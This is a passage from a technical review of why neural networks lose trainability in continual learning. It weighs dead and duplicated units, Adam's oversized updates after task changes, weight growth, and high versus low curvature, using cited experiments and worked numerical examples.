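In a more direct test, Sokar and colleagues took an agent's network that had many dormant units and a freshly initialised one, and trained both to imitate a well-performing agent. The fresh network kept improving, while the older one got worse and more of its units became dormant. But the older network also differed in its weights, features and curvature, so the test does not show that dormant units alone caused the failure.

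Robine and colleagues observed a similar loss of units on Continual ImageNet, where most firing rates fell towards zero as accuracy declined. Many units also stopped firing on the growing CIFAR-100 sequence, but the change was less severe. Their results suggest that linearised units, which fire on most inputs, matter too. On Continual ImageNet, resetting dormant units almost eliminated silent ones but left many firing on 75% to 95% of inputs, and accuracy was lower than with the other remedies they compared.

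### Keeping units active in Atari agents

The strongest evidence for this account comes from Abbas and colleagues, who trained Rainbow, an extension of the DQN agent, on a repeating sequence of Atari games, with 20 million frames on each game per visit. They measured how far the weights moved during the first half of each visit to the game Alien. By the tenth visit, this distance was 20% of what it had been on the first, compared with 75% for an agent that played only Alien for the same total time. The loss had grown, so the agent still had more to learn, but the gradients had almost vanished. In the two hidden layers nearest the output, fewer than 1% of the units' outputs were non-zero.

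That figure is an average over batches, so it does not mean that 99% of the units were dead. The average would be the same if each of the 512 units in a layer fired on 1% of inputs. No unit would then be dead, but each would receive a gradient on only 1% of inputs.

Abbas and colleagues then replaced ReLU with the concatenated ReLU, or CReLU, which turns each pre-activation into two outputs:

CReLU(z) = [max(0, z), max(0, −z)].

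One of the two outputs is positive whenever z is nonzero, so some gradient gets through. With this change, the agent performed at least as well on later visits to all five games in the sequence as it had on its first. It also kept learning across ten versions of Breakout, where the ReLU agent had declined.

Abbas and colleagues ruled out two simpler explanations for CReLU's benefit. CReLU doubles the number of outputs, which could help by making the network larger, but a version with half the parameters in most layers also kept its plasticity. CReLU could also just be better for these games, but agents with ReLU and CReLU did about equally well when they learned a single game from scratch. The experiments took a lot of computation, so each setting had only five runs, and the paper describes the results as demonstrations.

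CReLU prevents gradients from stopping, but units can still become linear. If a unit's pre-activation z is positive on every input, one output equals z and the other is always zero. The agents' recovery therefore suggests that they had failed because too little gradient got through, not because their units had become linear. The experiment does not separate the effect of dead units from that of curvature, because letting gradients through also restores curvature in the weights they reach.

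### The erasing phase

Lyle and colleagues trained a small network to memorise random labels for MNIST images, then shuffled the labels and continued training. Just after the shuffle, the network's predictions were confident and mostly wrong. The quickest way to reduce the loss was to make all its predictions less confident, and they became more uniform for roughly the first hundred steps. The researchers call this the erasing phase.

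A classifier can become less confident by shrinking its output weights or the features that enter the output layer. In this experiment, the features shrank. ReLU features are never negative, so shrinking them means lowering the positive pre-activations.

Gradient descent can easily lower a unit's pre-activations on every input at once. Take a unit with z = wᵀx, and let δᵢ be the derivative of the loss with respect to z on example i. A step of size η changes w by −ηΣᵢδᵢxᵢ, and therefore changes the pre-activation on example j by

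Δzⱼ = −η Σᵢ δᵢ xᵢᵀxⱼ.

Raw pixel values and ReLU outputs are never negative, so neither are the products xᵢᵀxⱼ. If lowering z would reduce the loss on all the examples where the unit is active, every non-zero δᵢ is positive, so the update cannot raise any pre-activation. Lyle and colleagues found that the update did lower z on every input for many units. A unit whose pre-activations range from −1 to 2 dies after two steps that each lower them by slightly more than 1. Steps this large are likely just after a switch, partly because Adam's running averages are out of date. Resetting those averages roughly halved the number of dead units.

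Other units moved the opposite way until z was positive on every input, which made the units linear. Convolutional networks with several activation functions also showed a burst of linearised units just after a task change.

Later in the task, the gradient starts to separate the classes. The signs of δᵢ then differ between examples, the terms in the sum partly cancel, and some units recover. Lyle and colleagues call this the disentanglement phase. If a network loses more units in each erasing phase than it recovers afterwards, the damage accumulates over many tasks. This would explain the jumps that Sokar and colleagues saw at each shuffle.

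### Regions that gradient descent cannot leave

Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, explain why lost units may never recover. They look for regions of parameter space that the gradient never points out of. If linear equations define such a region, gradient descent that starts inside it stays inside, at any step size and on any later task. They prove that both frozen and duplicated units create such regions.

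The proof for frozen units follows from backpropagation. If the slope of a unit's activation function is zero on every input, its incoming weights have zero gradient, so they stay constant. The theorem assumes that the slope stays zero on every input the network encounters. In the first layer, this must hold if the images stay the same, as in random-label tasks, because constant weights and inputs give constant pre-activations. It may not hold in a deeper layer, where changes in earlier layers can make the slope nonzero again, or on a new task with different images.

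Gradient descent cannot separate duplicated units, even though gradients still flow through them. Suppose two units have the same activation function, the same incoming weights and the same outgoing weights. They produce the same output on every input and receive the same error signal. The gradient of a weight is the output at its start times the error signal at its end, so corresponding weights have equal gradients. Each update therefore leaves the two units identical, and the network keeps behaving as if it had one unit fewer.

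The general theorem applies to groups of units whose members all receive the same total weight from each other group and all send the same total weight to it, even if the individual weights differ. Units within a group must share an activation function and have no connections to each other. If each group has two units, the weight matrix between two layers can change in only about a quarter as many independent ways. The same reduction occurs when half the units in each of two neighbouring layers die.

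Sampling small batches does not break the symmetry between two copies of a unit, because both receive the same batch. Adam does not break it either if its running averages start out equal for both copies. Dropout, which randomly switches units off during training, separates the copies, as does independent noise in the gradients. Weight decay can break some of the symmetries. To test this, Joudaki and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, doubled its width by duplicating units and trained it further. The copies stayed identical under ordinary training, but a single step with noise of about 1% of the gradient's size was enough to start separating them.

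A network can therefore escape duplicate units more easily than dead ones. Any small difference between two duplicates takes the network out of the region, but a ReLU with z below −1 on every input stays dead after any perturbation that moves z by less than 1.

The theorem shows that networks cannot leave these regions, but it does not show that ordinary training takes them there. Random starting weights are almost never exact duplicates, and near-duplicates can drift apart. Joudaki and colleagues found evidence that real networks come close to these regions by training four architectures on 40 tasks of five classes each from Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. In three of the architectures, the share of dead units rose as training accuracy fell. In the fourth, a vision transformer, duplicated units increased instead.

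The experiment's criteria for dead and duplicate units are loose, however. A unit counts as dead if its output is near zero on more than 95% of samples, so a unit that fires on 4% of inputs counts as dead even though it still learns. Two units count as duplicates if the cosine of the angle between their outputs exceeds 0.95, and the formula does not subtract the mean. Two units whose outputs average 10 and vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 have a cosine of about 0.99, so they would count as duplicates. The experiment shows that units become silent or similar, but not that networks enter the exact regions in the theorem.

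### Dead units do not track every failure

Some networks learn well with very few live units. Norton (2026), in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, describes agents that learned Pong through image-processing layers with random, untrained weights. The first trained layer had 64 units, and the agents reached expert play with 3 to 8 of them alive. But they took at least 8.9 times as many steps as an ordinary agent to reach an average score of zero.

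Norton traced many of the unit deaths to inputs that lie far from zero relative to how much they vary, as in a game with a bright, mostly unchanging screen. In Pong, subtracting the average screen raised the number of live units from 3–6 to 59–63 and made learning at least ten times faster. This fits the dead-unit account, but centring the inputs also removes a large constant component that can make the loss very sharp in one direction. In Breakout, centring left more units alive without clearly improving average scores. When Norton reduced the layer's learning rate instead, more units survived but the agents scored lower, perhaps because the lower rate slowed learning.

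The main counterexample comes from Lewandowski and colleagues, who found networks that lose trainability without accumulating dormant units. They trained networks on random labels for 1,280 MNIST images, varying only the activation function (ReLU, leaky ReLU, tanh or the identity, which gives a deep linear network). Each task lasted 200 passes through the images, and they averaged the results over 30 runs. All the non-linear networks fitted the first few tasks well. They then compared the error at the end of each task with four proposed causes: shrinking updates, dormant units, falling feature rank and growing weights.

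| Activation | Error over successive tasks | Explanation it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Rises above the linear network's | Growing weights: their size levels off |
| Leaky ReLU | Rises above the linear network's | Shrinking updates and dormant units: updates grow, and dormancy does not track the error |
| Tanh | Stays low at first, rises in a longer run | Falling feature rank: it drops early while the error stays low |
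| Identity | Stays low | Growing weights: they keep growing without harm |

(The appendix describes dormancy in the leaky ReLU network as "non-decreasing". The argument requires that it not increase, so this is probably a slip.)

Preserving the rank of the features did not keep the leaky ReLU network trainable either. With a penalty that keeps the feature rank high, both the rank and the error rose between the fifth and tenth tasks.

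The leaky ReLU result rules out fully dead units as a universal explanation, because leaky ReLUs always pass some gradient, but it is weaker evidence against saturation more broadly. With a slope of 0.01 for negative inputs, a leaky ReLU that is always on the negative side passes back 1% of the error signal, and two layers of such units in a row pass back 0.01%. Lewandowski and colleagues measured dormancy by how evenly activity was spread across units, which would not detect units that had become linear in this way.

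Linear units alone cannot explain the failure, though, since a network made entirely of them kept learning these 1,280 images, which a linear function is enough to fit. On the full MNIST dataset, the linear network's error was high from the start but stayed constant. Linearisation can therefore limit what a network can fit, but it does not explain why the leaky ReLU network did worse than a linear one on the small dataset.

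Experiments with other activations and larger models also suggest that unit death is only part of the problem. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) reports severe loss of plasticity with ReLU and tanh, and milder but still significant loss with ELU, which curves smoothly towards a constant for negative inputs instead of cutting off at zero as ReLU does. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found that dormant units increased in language models with 53 million and 106 million parameters, mostly in a single layer. In the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the units in the eighth layer were dormant. A model with 12 million parameters lost plasticity without any such increase. Dormancy is measured relative to the layer's average activity, so a few very active units could account for part of the 95% figure.

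### Curvature in a network with two hidden units

A very small network shows how dead units flatten the loss, and how the same flatness can arise without them. Let the output be

f(x) = a₁ max(0, w₁x − 1) + a₂ max(0, w₂x − 1),

with both biases fixed at −1, so that each unit has two trainable weights, w and a. The training inputs are 2, 3, 5 and 6, and the loss is half the sum of squared errors. Set a₁ = a₂ = 1 and w₁ = 1, which makes the first unit active on every input, and vary w₂. For squared error the Gauss-Newton matrix is JᵀJ, whose rank is the number of independent ways in which small weight changes can alter the four outputs.

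| w₂ | Second unit | Gauss-Newton rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Active on two inputs, off on two | 4 |
| 0.1 | Dead | 2 |
| 1 | Identical to the first | 2 |
| 2 | Active on every input, but different from the first | 2 |

At w₂ = 0.25, the columns of J are independent, and small weight changes can move the four outputs in any combination. At w₂ = 0.1, the second unit is off on every input, so small changes to w₂ and a₂ don't change the outputs. The rows and columns for these two weights are zero in both the full Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix.

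At w₂ = 1, no unit is dead and all four weights affect the output, but the derivatives for the second unit repeat those for the first, so the rank is again 2. At w₂ = 2, the units are neither dead nor identical, but both are linear on these inputs, so small changes to any of the four weights can only add a straight line to the outputs. In all three cases, gradient descent can barely begin to correct an error pattern such as +1, −1, −1, +1, which has no straight-line component.

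The full Hessian differs between duplicate and dead units. Along directions that separate two identical units, the Gauss-Newton curvature is zero, but the residual term R contributes two eigenvalues, c and −c, where c = Σᵢrᵢxᵢ and rᵢ is the error on input xᵢ. If every output is 1 too high, c is 16. The gradient along these directions is zero, so ordinary training leaves the units identical. The negative eigenvalue lets a small perturbation grow, so noise can separate them. The dead unit's rows in the Hessian are all zero, so a small perturbation to that unit does not grow.

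Unit death is therefore one cause of a flat loss, and other causes remain even when it is prevented. A leaky ReLU network can still lose Gauss-Newton rank when its units become duplicates or stay on one side of zero, even if no unit becomes inactive.

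## The case that exploding gradients, unstable optimisers and growing weights are the cause

A network can also stop learning because its optimiser makes updates of the wrong size. When the task changes suddenly, the gradients may be far larger than those the optimiser has adjusted to, and the oversized updates can wreck the network within a few dozen steps. Over many tasks, growing weights can make ordinary updates too disruptive, or so small relative to the weights that the network hardly changes.

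If this were the whole explanation, better optimiser settings and a limit on the weights should be enough to keep any network trainable.

### Gradient size and curvature

Gradient and curvature can each be large while the other is zero. The loss 1,000x has a gradient of 1,000 everywhere and no curvature, and the loss 500x² has a curvature of 1,000 even at its minimum, where the gradient is zero.

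Gradients explode because backpropagation multiplies derivatives from layer to layer. In a chain of 20 linear units with weights of 1.5 and an input of 1, the derivative of the output with respect to the first weight is 1.5¹⁹, or about 2,200. With weights of 0.5, it is about 0.000002.

The gradient and the Gauss-Newton curvature both depend on the network's derivatives, but with a squared loss only the gradient also depends on the error. Suppose an output has derivative J with respect to a weight, error r and loss ½r². The gradient is then rJ and the Gauss-Newton curvature is J². If J is 100 and r is 0.001, the gradient is only 0.1 while the curvature is 10,000. A new target can immediately raise r to 1 without changing J, which raises the gradient to 100.

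With cross-entropy, a confident mistake produces a large gradient and very little curvature. When a confident classifier receives new labels, its loss is therefore steep but nearly linear at first, and the curvature increases as the loss falls.

### Adam's updates after a task change

Besides v, the running average of each parameter's squared gradients, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradients g themselves:

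m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g, and v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g².

Each step changes the parameter by −ηm/(√v + ϵ), apart from a correction that matters only early in training. When the gradient is steady, m/√v is 1 and the parameter moves by the learning rate η. The usual decay rates are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, so a gradient's contribution to m halves in about 7 steps and its contribution to v halves in about 700.

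Suppose a parameter's gradient has been 0.001 for a long time and jumps to 1 when the task changes. On the first new step, m becomes 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1009, and v becomes about 0.001, whose square root is 0.0316. The update is therefore 0.1009/0.0316, or about 3.2, times the learning rate. Because m adjusts to the new gradient faster than v does, the updates keep growing for about 12 steps and peak at 6.6 times the learning rate.

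Ellis, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Adam on Local Time*, derive the general formula. If the gradient grows by a factor k, the n-th update after the change, in units of the learning rate, is

(β₁ⁿ + k(1 − β₁ⁿ)) / √(β₂ⁿ + k²(1 − β₂ⁿ)).

The table shows the result for k = 1,000.

| Decay rates | Step 1 | Step 12 | Step 100 | Step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 | 3.2 | 6.6 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
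| β₁ = β₂ = 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.85 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

When the two decay rates are equal, m and √v are a mean and a root mean square of the gradients with the same weighting. A mean cannot exceed the root mean square, so the update never exceeds the learning rate, however the gradients change. With the usual decay rates, the update peaks at 5.2 times the learning rate after a tenfold jump in gradient size, and would peak at 6.6 times if the jump were infinite.

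These factors can do harm because a hidden unit adds up the changes in many weights. The pixel values of an average MNIST image, scaled between 0 and 1, sum to about 100, so if every weight into a first-layer unit falls by 0.001, the unit's pre-activation falls by about 0.1. Over the first 12 steps in the example, the usual decay rates move each weight by a total of 69 times the learning rate, which at a learning rate of 0.001 lowers the pre-activation by about 7. Equal decay rates lower it by 0.8. A drop of 7 would kill most ReLU units, and in the erasing phase the gradient pushes many units down on every input at once.

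Adam avoids the problem at the start of training through its bias correction. *Adafactor* (2018), which introduced a memory-saving relative of Adam, shows that this correction is equivalent to starting β₂ at zero and raising it gradually towards 0.999, so on the first step v equals the current squared gradient. By the time the task changes, β₂ has usually reached its final value, at which v adapts slowly, and the optimiser does not reset it.

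### Default Adam on random labels

Lyle and colleagues demonstrated this failure in 2023. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to memorise random labels for 5,000 MNIST images, then redrew the labels and continued training. With a learning rate of 0.001 and the usual decay rates, training soon diverged. Most of the ReLU units saturated, and the network did no better than a trivial predictor on a task that a newly initialised copy could solve perfectly. When they lowered β₂ to 0.9 and added 0.001 to v inside the square root, the network stayed stable.

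This is good causal evidence for one kind of failure, because changing the optimiser's settings removed the collapse while the network and tasks stayed the same. The optimiser caused the damage, which persisted into later tasks through dead units.

However, the experiment changed two settings together, and the added constant may account for much of the improvement. The square root of 0.001 is about 0.03. In a network with nearly 1.9 million weights, most individual gradients are probably far smaller than that, so Adam's denominator is almost constant and the optimiser behaves much like gradient descent with momentum. Lyle and colleagues point out that DQN and similar agents often use an unusually large constant in the denominator, which suggests that practitioners had already found this remedy by trial and error.

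Ellis and colleagues tried a smaller change to Adam in reinforcement learning, where they confirmed that gradients grow significantly after the objective changes. Their method, Adam-Rel, keeps m and v but resets Adam's step count at each change, which restores the early correction. In the worked example, this reduces every update to about the size of the learning rate. On ten Atari games, DQN agents reached 65.7% of human performance with Adam-Rel, 28.8% with ordinary Adam, and 23.5% when they also reset m and v.

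The poor result for full resets counts against the idea that old gradients do harm mainly by pointing in the wrong direction, which Kastner and colleagues list among the possible mechanisms of plasticity loss. But Adam-Rel's success doesn't clearly show that oversized updates are the cause either, because resetting the count also acts as a learning-rate schedule, and schedules often help on a fixed task too. Even if the gradient doesn't jump at all, the reset cuts the updates to 32% of the learning rate at first and 15% after 12 steps, before they recover to 80% after 1,000.

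Dohare and colleagues recommended setting Adam's two decay rates equal to prevent collapse in reinforcement learning, but doing so made no significant difference in Ellis and colleagues' tests on the game Craftax. Lowering β₂ also risks making Adam diverge. *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2026) proves that this can happen for many values of β₁ when β₂ is small, and that the boundary between convergence and divergence depends on the problem and the batch size.

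### Growing weights

Weights tend to grow during training, and their growth has opposite effects on curvature in networks with and without normalisation layers.

If every weight in an L-layer ReLU network without biases grows by a factor of c, the outputs grow by a factor of cᴸ. Their derivatives with respect to the weights grow by cᴸ⁻¹, so for squared error the Gauss-Newton curvature grows by c²ᴸ⁻².

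Now suppose that a normalisation step rescales each layer's output to a fixed size. Multiplying the weights by c then leaves the network's function f unchanged, so f(cθ) = f(θ), and the layers are called scale-invariant. Differentiating once and then again with respect to θ gives

c∇f(cθ) = ∇f(θ), and c²∇²f(cθ) = ∇²f(θ).

The gradient at the larger weights is smaller by a factor of c, and the Hessian by a factor of c². The same holds for any loss computed from f.

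| Effect of doubling every weight | Outputs | Derivatives of the outputs | Gauss-Newton curvature, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four ReLU layers, no normalisation | × 16 | × 8 | × 64 |
| Scale-invariant layers | × 1 | × ½ | × ¼ |

Growing weights can thus support either curvature account, depending on the architecture. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) names both effects as possible causes of lost plasticity. (With cross-entropy, more confident predictions can mask the growth in the first row until the labels change.)

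In 2024, Lyle and colleagues studied weight growth by training several architectures for 15 million steps on CIFAR-10 with repeatedly redrawn labels. Weight size tended to rise with sharpness, and larger weights accompanied lost plasticity in every architecture. Networks with normalisation got worse gradually as their weights grew, while in networks without normalisation the weights grew quickly and then levelled off as units saturated.

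Weights can also grow at different rates in different layers. In a small network learning targets that rose and fell together, the researchers found that the input, hidden and output weights grew at markedly different rates, and the network sometimes then had difficulty with a new task. With such an imbalance, a single learning rate changes the output too much through one layer and too little through another. This resembles the earlier example with weights of 10 and 0.1, except that here training produces the imbalance.

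### Effective step size under normalisation

The effective step size is how much an optimiser changes the weights relative to their size. In a scale-invariant layer, only the direction of the weights matters, and rotating a longer vector by the same angle takes a larger step. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning*, define the effective step size as η/‖θ‖² for plain gradient descent and η/‖θ‖ for updates of fixed length. Adam is closer to the second case. If the weights triple in size, the effective step size falls to a ninth under gradient descent and to about a third under Adam.

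Scale-invariant weights grow almost inevitably. Since changing their length does not change the loss, the gradient is perpendicular to θ, and by Pythagoras

‖θ − η∇L‖² = ‖θ‖² + η²‖∇L‖².

Every step of gradient descent therefore lengthens the weights. If each step has length s and is perpendicular to the weights, their squared length grows by s² per step. Once this growth is much larger than the initial squared length, the effective step size is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of steps, so it is a tenth as large after a million steps as after ten thousand. Such a network never stops changing completely, but it changes less and less in the steps that each task allows.

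Lyle and colleagues trained otherwise identical networks with and without layer normalisation on CIFAR-10 images with random labels, which they redrew 500 times. Performance fell in both cases. Without normalisation, the derivatives of the outputs grew to unstable values as the weights grew, while with normalisation the derivatives shrank sharply.

The researchers then rescaled the weights of the normalised network to their initial size after every task. This leaves the outputs of a scale-invariant network unchanged, yet the network continued to learn as well as a freshly initialised one. The rescaling does not revive dead units or alter what the network has learned, but it does change the curvature. Halving the weights quadruples both the Hessian and gradient descent's effective step size. In such a network, these are two descriptions of the same change, so the experiment cannot show that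 one matters and the other doesn't.

Another experiment confirms that weight growth acts as a hidden learning-rate schedule. Lyle and colleagues trained pairs of networks from the same starting weights on the same data, keeping the weight norm constant in one and letting it grow in the other. When they lowered each layer's learning rate in the constant-norm network to match the effective step size in the other, the two networks followed identical paths.

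A falling effective step size is not always harmful. On single Atari games, Rainbow agents with weights of fixed length often did worse than agents whose weights could grow. Explicitly decaying the learning rate of the fixed-length agents removed the difference, perhaps because some parts of the value function require small steps. The decay becomes harmful when it continues into a new task. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) reports that preventing excessive decay reduces plasticity loss, and that raising the effective learning rate again can restore much of the useful feature learning from early in training.

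"Effective step size" has a second meaning, and the two quantities can move in opposite directions. Baveja and colleagues use the term for Adam's multiplier, roughly η/√v, without dividing by the size of the weights. They found that this multiplier drifted upwards over successive tasks in the first layer of a network, even with a penalty on large weights. If scale-invariant weights triple, their gradients fall to a third and Adam's multiplier triples. The update keeps the same length but is a third as large relative to the weights, so a rising multiplier does not by itself show that the network is taking larger steps.

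### Failures with stable optimisers and ordinary weights

Networks also lose trainability when the optimiser's stored state is not at fault. In 2023, Lyle and colleagues found that resetting only this state did not improve plasticity in their classification games. Their later study of large targets in reinforcement learning gave each saved network a fresh optimiser for the probe tasks, and still measured a loss of plasticity. The language models that became slower at learning Vietnamese also had fresh optimisers.

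Adam's burst of large updates also cannot by itself explain a steady decline over hundreds of tasks. The burst is about as strong at the second task change as at the thousandth, because its peak is limited to 6.6 times the learning rate. Such a decline requires something that accumulates in the network, such as dead units, larger weights or altered curvature.

Long reinforcement-learning runs support the same conclusion. *Addressing Loss of Plasticity and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2024) trained simulated robots with PPO, a common method for directly improving an agent's behaviour. Performance eventually collapsed with Adam but kept improving with another optimiser that rescales gradients in the same kind of way, so this rescaling alone is not enough to cause the collapse.

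Exploding gradients explain even less, because gradients shrank in Lewandowski and colleagues' failing leaky ReLU networks and almost vanished in Abbas and colleagues' Atari agents. Shrinking gradients do not reliably predict failure either. Baveja and colleagues compared two networks whose gradients both decayed over 40 random-label tasks, and the one whose gradients decayed faster remained trainable.

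Adam responds to the ratio between new and old gradients, so a smaller gradient at the start of a task could still trigger a burst of large updates if the gradients at the end of the previous task had shrunk even more. This may explain trouble in the first few hundred steps of a task, but not why the network then fails to recover in the tens of thousands of steps that some experiments allow.

Weights can grow in networks that keep learning as well as in those that fail. Lewandowski and colleagues' deep linear network kept learning while its weights grew, and the 128-agent test showed no consistent correlation between weight growth and lost trainability. Baveja and colleagues saw similar growth in two leaky ReLU networks, only one of which failed badly. On Continual ImageNet, Robine and colleagues found that weight size distinguished the two architectures they used but not the training methods.

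These mismatches don't rule out weight growth as a cause in some networks, since the harm depends on the architecture and the learning rate. Experiments that limit weight growth are more informative. With layer normalisation alone, one of Lyle and colleagues' convolutional networks lost plasticity in long runs. Adding a penalty on large weights prevented this, so weight growth was part of the problem. But on a sequence of wildlife photographs from different camera locations, a network with the penalty and no normalisation still got worse, so weight growth could not have been the whole cause there. In Atari agents playing Seaquest, the weights stayed several orders of magnitude below the size that had caused trouble in image classification, and penalising them did not help.

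Park and colleagues (2025), in *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling*, call unbounded weight growth one of the main causes of plasticity loss. Their method, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, improved results on both changing tasks and single tasks, so some of the benefit may not come from restoring lost trainability.

### When a large step and a sharp loss are the same event

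If the loss kept falling in a straight line along the direction of a step, no step would be too large. A step overshoots only because the loss curves upwards along the way, so an "unstable optimiser" and an "excessively sharp loss" can describe the same failure.

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, show this in the simplest possible setting. They ran Adam on the loss ½θ², whose curvature λ is 1 everywhere. Gradient descent converges on this loss at any learning rate below 2. With Adam, at far smaller learning rates, the loss fell steadily and then suddenly shot up. As θ approached zero, the gradients shrank, v shrank with them, and the multiplier η/√v grew. With momentum, the stability condition is

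(η/√v) × λ < 2(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁),

and the right-hand side is 38 when β₁ is 0.9. The spikes began when the multiplier reached about 38. The gradients then grew again, but v responded too slowly to bring the multiplier back down.

The curvature in this example never changed, so the optimiser caused the instability. The sharpness adjusted for Adam still rose past its limit, as the sharpness account would predict. Someone who tracked only the adjusted sharpness could not tell whether the loss had become sharper or Adam's multiplier had grown.

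After a task change, both can happen at once. In the worked example, √v is 0.0316 on the first new step. If we treat v as constant and the learning rate is 0.001, Adam is stable along that parameter up to a curvature of about 1,200. This limit rises to 38,000 once v has caught up. Suppose the curvature there is 5,000 on the new task, whereas confident predictions had reduced it to 20 on the old one. Training is then unstable along that parameter for about the first 17 updates and stable afterwards. A β₂ of 0.9 would prevent the instability by raising the initial limit to about 12,000, and a flatter loss would also prevent it, so neither the optimiser nor the curvature is the sole cause.

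*Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* analyses agents whose gradients and sharpness both grow without limit as their exploration noise shrinks. In this analysis, smaller steps only postpone the agents' collapse, because they don't stop the sharpness from growing.

The two accounts differ when a large step has an effect that can't be predicted from the local curvature. When the labels change, a confident classifier starts on a steep, nearly straight part of the loss, where the Hessian barely limits the first step. That step can still push a ReLU unit's input below zero on every example. A ReLU is linear on either side of zero, so this risk doesn't appear in the Hessian measured before the step. The Hessian measured afterwards shows a flat direction along the unit's weights.

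## Whether high, low or unstable curvature predicts failure

One curvature account attributes lost trainability to eigenvalues that grow too large, and the other to eigenvalues that shrink towards zero. Both can describe the same slow training run, depending on how the experimenter chooses the step size.

### Two descriptions of one slowdown

If a quadratic loss has curvature 100 in one direction and 0.1 in the other, gradient descent is stable only at step sizes below 2/100, or 0.02. Just below that limit, each step multiplies the error in the flatter direction by about 0.998, so halving that error takes about 350 steps.

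If the larger curvature rises to 1,000, the step-size limit drops to 0.002, and halving the error in the flat direction takes about 3,500 steps at that lower step size. If the larger curvature instead stays at 100 and the smaller one falls to 0.01, the step size can stay near 0.02, but halving the error again takes about 3,500 steps. At the largest stable step size, the number of steps is roughly 0.35λ₁/λ₂, so it depends only on the ratio of the two curvatures.

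Researchers who retune the step size for every network therefore can't tell from slow learning alone which eigenvalue has changed. Relative rank and the size of the fast subspace that Prakash and colleagues define don't show which one either, because both can shrink when the top eigenvalue grows and the step size falls in response.

With the step size fixed near 0.02, a curvature of 1,000 multiplies the error in the sharp direction by about −19 at each step, and training diverges almost at once. With curvatures of 100 and 0.01 and the same step size, the loss falls smoothly but slowly.

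### Predictions that separate the accounts

The best way to tell the accounts apart is to train copies of one saved network on the same new task, each with a different step size. The table gives each account's predictions for plain gradient descent.

| Change made to a copy | If the loss is too sharp | If the loss is too flat |
|---|---|---|
| None | The loss jumps, oscillates or diverges | The loss falls smoothly and slowly |
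| Smaller step size | Training becomes stable, though flat directions may still be slow | Learning slows in proportion |
| Larger step size | The instability gets worse | Learning speeds up until the sharpest direction becomes unstable |
| More steps | Little improvement unless the sharpness falls | Steady improvement |

These predictions are less clear-cut in real networks. Self-stabilisation can turn divergence into a few spikes, and Adam takes larger steps along directions with small gradients. A network can also have both problems, which would explain why Lyle and colleagues' learning curves on probe tasks became shallower and more erratic.

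Most evidence about step sizes comes from changing them for a whole sequence of tasks, which is harder to interpret. On Continual ImageNet, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* reports that a step size of 0.01 gave the best accuracy on the first two tasks but later did worse than a linear network. With smaller step sizes, accuracy rose before it fell, and with a step size of 0.1, training diverged. The later decline at 0.01 seems to count against large steps, but Lewandowski and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that larger steps can prevent loss of plasticity by amplifying gradient randomness.

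*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* also favours larger steps, at least temporarily. But in its experiments, raising the effective learning rate mainly improves generalisation, and the rate has to come down again so that the network can make fine adjustments.

These results may be compatible. The step size on earlier tasks affects the weights a network brings to a new task, and the step size on the new task determines how quickly it can learn from there. A large step size could damage a network over hundreds of tasks and still be the best choice for one whose loss landscape has already become too flat.

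*The Dual Nature of Plasticity Loss in Deep Continual Learning* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) also describes two opposite failures, but uses Lyapunov exponents, which measure how quickly small differences grow or shrink, instead of loss curvature. Very negative exponents accompany collapsed representations and an inability to learn. Networks with very positive exponents still train well but their test accuracy falls, so only the first failure is a loss of trainability in the sense used here.

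### Networks that defeat single indicators

Baveja and colleagues looked for pairs of networks in which a proposed warning sign did not match the outcome. They trained small networks on random-label MNIST with Adam, varying the activation function, learning rate and weight penalty.

In one comparison, Hessian rank stayed high both in a network with an L2 penalty on large weights and in one with a Wasserstein penalty, which keeps the overall distribution of the weights close to its initial shape. Yet accuracy with the L2 penalty fell to about 0.1, which is chance for ten classes, while accuracy with the Wasserstein penalty stayed at about 0.65.

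In a comparison of two leaky ReLU networks with leak factors of 0.7 and 0.3, sharpness rose in both, but only the network with a factor of 0.7 suffered a catastrophic loss of trainability.

Indicators not based on curvature predicted lost trainability no better. Unit-sign entropy, which is low when a unit's pre-activation has the same sign on most inputs, stayed stable in a network that lost trainability and fell in one that remained more trainable. The ratio of gradient size to weight size fell in both a deep linear network and a leaky ReLU network, but only the leaky ReLU network stopped learning.

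Curvature could still explain the failures, even though the rank and sharpness comparisons show that a network can fail while its measured rank stays high and can keep learning while its sharpness rises. The relative rank that Baveja and colleagues measured, from the gradients of 100 examples, would not change if every eigenvalue shrank by the same factor. Rising sharpness does harm only if it exceeds what the optimiser can tolerate, which may have happened in only one of the two leaky ReLU networks.

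The paper's results on rank under the L2 penalty also seem to conflict. The comparison above shows high rank alongside collapsed accuracy, but a later plot shows rank falling under ordinary training with the same kind of penalty. The learning rate may explain the difference, since it was 0.0001 in the first experiment and 0.001 by default elsewhere. If so, the L2 network can fail with or without a fall in rank, and the counterexample holds only at the lower learning rate.

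### The limit from gradient noise

A step can also be too large because the gradient is unreliable. Let g be the true gradient of the loss and ĝ = g + ξ the estimate from a batch of B examples. The noise ξ averages to zero, and its expected squared length is σ²/B, where σ² is the variance of a single example's gradient. If the curvature along the step is at most β, a step of size α changes the loss on average by no more than

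−α‖g‖² + ½α²β(‖g‖² + σ²/B).

The first term is the progress that the true gradient makes. The second is the cost of curvature, which noise increases because random movements also climb the sides of the valley. The sum is negative, so that the loss falls on average, if

α < (2/β) × ‖g‖²/(‖g‖² + σ²/B).

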